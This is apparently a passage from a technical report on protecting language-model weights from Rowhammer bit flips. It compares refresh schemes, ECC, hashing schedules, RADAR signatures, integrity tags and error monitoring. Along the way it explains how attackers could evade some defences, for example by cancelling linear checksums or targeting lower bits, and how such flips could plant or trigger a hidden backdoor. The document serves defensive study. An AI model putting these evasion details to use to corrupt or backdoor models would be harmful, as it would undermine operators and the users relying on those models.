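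Taneja and Qureshi argue that these switches leave gaps. When Sigries returns to its table, the table starts from zero, although a row may already have hundreds of activations since its neighbours' last refresh. Microsoft knew that the switch in the other direction could be unsafe and limited the exposure to one hour per year for each section. But a large server has thousands of sections, and an attacker who targets them in turn can find one exposed at almost any moment. They estimate that such an attack would succeed in about a second, compared with 13 years under PARA. Microsoft has not published Sigries's settings, so they had to infer them, and they also propose a competing design. Their analysis is therefore a reason for concern but does not prove that the deployed system is vulnerable.

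Intel has a controller-based defence, pseudo target row refresh, which is meant to refresh the victim rows directly, but the controller's map of which rows are neighbours may be wrong. Chips rearrange row addresses internally and replace defective rows with spares, so rows with consecutive addresses may not be neighbours. Cojocar and Leong write that Intel tests modules and works with memory makers to improve its maps.

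Software can also keep the attacker's data away from the model's. *Siloz*, by Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, presents a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that places each customer's data in separate regions of DRAM. One customer's hammering then can't reach another's weights, but this doesn't protect a model from a malicious program in the same virtual machine. Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues (2026) instead limit how fast a program can access memory, so that it can't hammer quickly enough to flip bits.

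### Hashing the weights

Weights don't change during inference, so software can check them with a hash, a short value computed from the data. The operator computes the hash once from a trusted copy and stores it safely. A program later recomputes it from the weights in memory, and a different result means at least one bit has changed. Unlike ECC, a hash has no limit on the number of flips it can detect.

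The type of hash matters against an attacker. A checksum such as CRC-32 misses only about one in four billion cases of random damage, but it is linear, like the syndrome of an error-correcting code, so each flip changes it in a predictable way. An attacker who can flip 32 bits with independent effects on the checksum can always find some combination of them that cancels the effect of the flip they want. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has no such shortcut, even if the attacker knows the weights and the algorithm.

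A program can hash the model in small blocks and check each block at regular intervals. The main weakness is the time between checks. If one processor core can hash 1 GB per second, hashing a 7 GB model takes seven seconds.

| Schedule | Longest delay before detection | Average delay | Use of one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 100% |
| Every minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 12% |
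| Every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.2% |
| Every hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.2% |

None of these schedules is fast enough to prevent harm. An attacker can spend hours looking for weak cells in memory that does not yet hold the model, then place the model there, and the final hammering may take only about a second. A server with a memory bandwidth of 307 GB per second could read a 7 GB model at most 44 times a second. In ten minutes it might therefore produce up to 26,000 word fragments with damaged weights, and a single input containing the trigger is enough to activate a hidden backdoor.

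An attacker can't easily remove the evidence of a flip before the next check, because most weak cells flip in only one direction and more hammering will not restore the original bit. If the operator keeps records of the model's outputs, they can also identify the suspect outputs after a failed check, which are all those produced since that block last passed. An attacker who has taken over the operating system could disable the checker, which is one reason to have a separate machine verify the results.

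The program also has to read the copy that the model uses. If the model runs on a GPU, hashing the copy in main memory won't reveal a flip in the GPU's memory.

### Faster checks and reloading

Some detectors give up the strength of a cryptographic hash so they can check weights every time the model uses them. RADAR, a 2021 design for int8 models, divides the weights into groups and stores two bits for each group. These come from the sum *M* of the group's weights:

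signature = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 4

If the weights in a group add up to 300, the signature is 2. If the top bit of one weight then flips, changing it from 50 to −78, the sum falls to 172 and the signature becomes 1. A single top-bit flip always changes the sum by 128, so the check always detects it. It also detects two top-bit flips in the same direction, but two in opposite directions cancel out. To make this cancellation harder to exploit, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract.

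With 512 weights per group, the signatures for a 7 GB int8 model take only 3.4 MB. When a signature does not match, RADAR sets the whole group to zero, which usually does less harm than a large wrong weight. The check is much weaker for lower bits. A flip in the second-highest bit changes the sum by 64, so it changes the signature only about half the time. An attacker who knows the scheme could target these bits instead, but would probably need more flips.

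Reloading the weights from a trusted copy repairs any number of flips. A 7 GB model loads in two seconds from a solid-state drive that reads 3.5 GB per second, a typical speed. If the program stores a hash for each 1 MB block, it can reload only the damaged blocks, and the 7,000 hashes take up 224 kB. An operator could also reload the model every hour without any checks, which limits how long a flip lasts but does not detect it.

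The reload has to read the model file from the drive itself, because operating systems often keep recently read files in DRAM and reopening the file may return the same damaged data. The new copy should also go into different DRAM rows if possible, because an attacker who has found weak cells in the old rows can flip them again.

### Why encryption is not enough

Many server processors can encrypt everything they store in memory, which hides the weights from anyone who reads the memory directly. But Google judges that encryption offers "no valuable defense against Rowhammer" unless it also provides cryptographic integrity, which detects changes to the data.

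Encryption can make the damage from a bit flip worse in a float16 model. Memory encryption commonly works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight weights. If one encrypted bit flips and ECC does not correct it, the whole block decrypts to random-looking data. The top exponent bit of each weight then has an even chance of being 1, so in 255 cases out of 256 at least one weight becomes 2 or larger in magnitude or is not a finite number. In about 93% of cases, at least one weight reaches a magnitude of 256 or more or is not finite. Almost any flip can therefore ruin an encrypted model, whereas only one flip in sixteen hits a top exponent bit when the model is not encrypted.

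Encryption makes precise changes harder. A backdoor that depends on doubling one chosen weight won't work if the flip scrambles eight weights at once. Encryption therefore helps against some subtle attacks, but not against one that only aims to break the model.

With integrity tags, the processor stores a message authentication code with each block of data and checks it on every read. This code is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The check stops an attacker who knows the layout but not the key, which the keyed parity in SANAI does not. Longer tags take more memory but make altered data less likely to pass the check by chance.

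| Tag for each 64 bytes | Extra memory | Extra for a 7 GB model | Chance that damaged data passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3.1% | 0.22 GB | 1 in 65,536 |
| 32 bits | 6.25% | 0.44 GB | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 64 bits | 12.5% | 0.88 GB | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 |

Reading the tags also takes bandwidth, and checking them adds some delay. Weights can use fewer tags because they never change and the model reads them mostly in order. A 64-bit tag for every 4 KB would add only 0.2% to the memory, but the processor would have to read all 4 KB before it could verify any of it. General-purpose systems often add counters as well, so that an attacker can't put back old data with its old, valid tag. Weights that never change don't need these counters because they have no older version to restore.

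A tag detects damage but can't repair it, so the machine still has to stop or reload the block. Lin and colleagues list integrity protection among the defences that would prevent their GPU exploits, but they note that no one has explored how much hardware defences would slow GPUs or how much storage they would use.

According to Cojocar and Leong, Intel's cryptographic ECC applies a nonlinear transformation with a secret key to data before storing it, and can still correct errors. An attacker therefore can't work out in advance which flips the code will miss. Cojocar and Leong describe its integrity guarantees as stronger than those of ordinary ECC, but give no figures for its overhead or detection rate.

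### Watching the error count

On a machine with system-level ECC, a sudden rise in corrected errors can signal an attack, and monitoring for it adds almost no overhead. A desktop with only on-die ECC provides no such signal.

On GPUs, the corrected-error count soon becomes unreliable as a warning sign. Lin and colleagues found that the other warning sign, the replacement of damaged rows with spares, appears only after an uncorrectable error, so an attacker who avoids such errors can corrupt data silently without triggering it. Nvidia's tools also show the corrected-error count to programs without special privileges, which helps an attacker find weak cells.

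A high error count does not prove an attack, because a single failing GPU can log huge numbers of errors by itself. The location of the errors is more informative, since a defective cell tends to fail repeatedly at the same address, while an attacker searching for weak cells causes errors in many different rows. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* cites a rule that treats three or more flips in one row as a sign of Rowhammer, but warns that there is not yet a reliable way to distinguish accidents from attacks.

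The same paper presents HammerWatch, which sends the evidence to another machine for a decision. It adds each ECC error and PRAC alert to a chain of hashes in a security chip. An attacker who later takes over the operating system can suppress new entries but can't erase old ones without breaking the chain. HammerWatch reliably separated benign from malicious behaviour in a test with 20,000 simulated memory access patterns, but real workloads may be harder to classify.

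### How the defences compare with stronger ECC

Preventive defences such as PRAC apply equally to Rowhammer flips in one codeword or in many, but they do not protect against radiation or a failed circuit. Hashes and tags detect errors whatever their cause.

| Defence | Random faults | One targeted flip | Several flips in one codeword | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED | Corrects one flip per codeword | Corrects it | Detects two, may miss three | 12.5% more memory |
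| DDR5 ECC with 16 check bytes per 64 | Corrects up to eight wrong bytes | Corrects it | Corrects up to eight wrong bytes | 25% more memory |
| Tripled refresh | Little effect | Stopped Phoenix | Stopped Phoenix | 8.4% slower |
| PRAC | No effect | Prevents it if well designed | Prevents them if well designed | 8.4% slower in simulation |
| Hash every 10 minutes | Detects within 10 minutes | Detects within 10 minutes | Detects within 10 minutes | 1.2% of one core |
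| Integrity tags | Detects on reading | Detects on reading | Detects on reading | 0.2% to 12.5% more memory |
| Encryption alone | No protection | Prevents precise changes only | Prevents precise changes only | Some delay |
| Error-count monitoring | Warns if ECC reports them | Warns if ECC reports it | May miss silent corruption | Very little |

Stronger ECC is the only defence in the table that can repair a wrong bit while the model keeps running. This makes it the best choice for random faults, which on most machines are far more common than attacks. Against targeted flips, it works much better alongside prevention, which makes double and triple flips in one codeword much rarer.

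On a desktop without system-level ECC, hashing and reloading are the most practical additions because they need no new hardware. An hourly check of a 7 GB model takes seven seconds on one core and would detect a flip in any weight, including the double flips that on-die ECC lets through.
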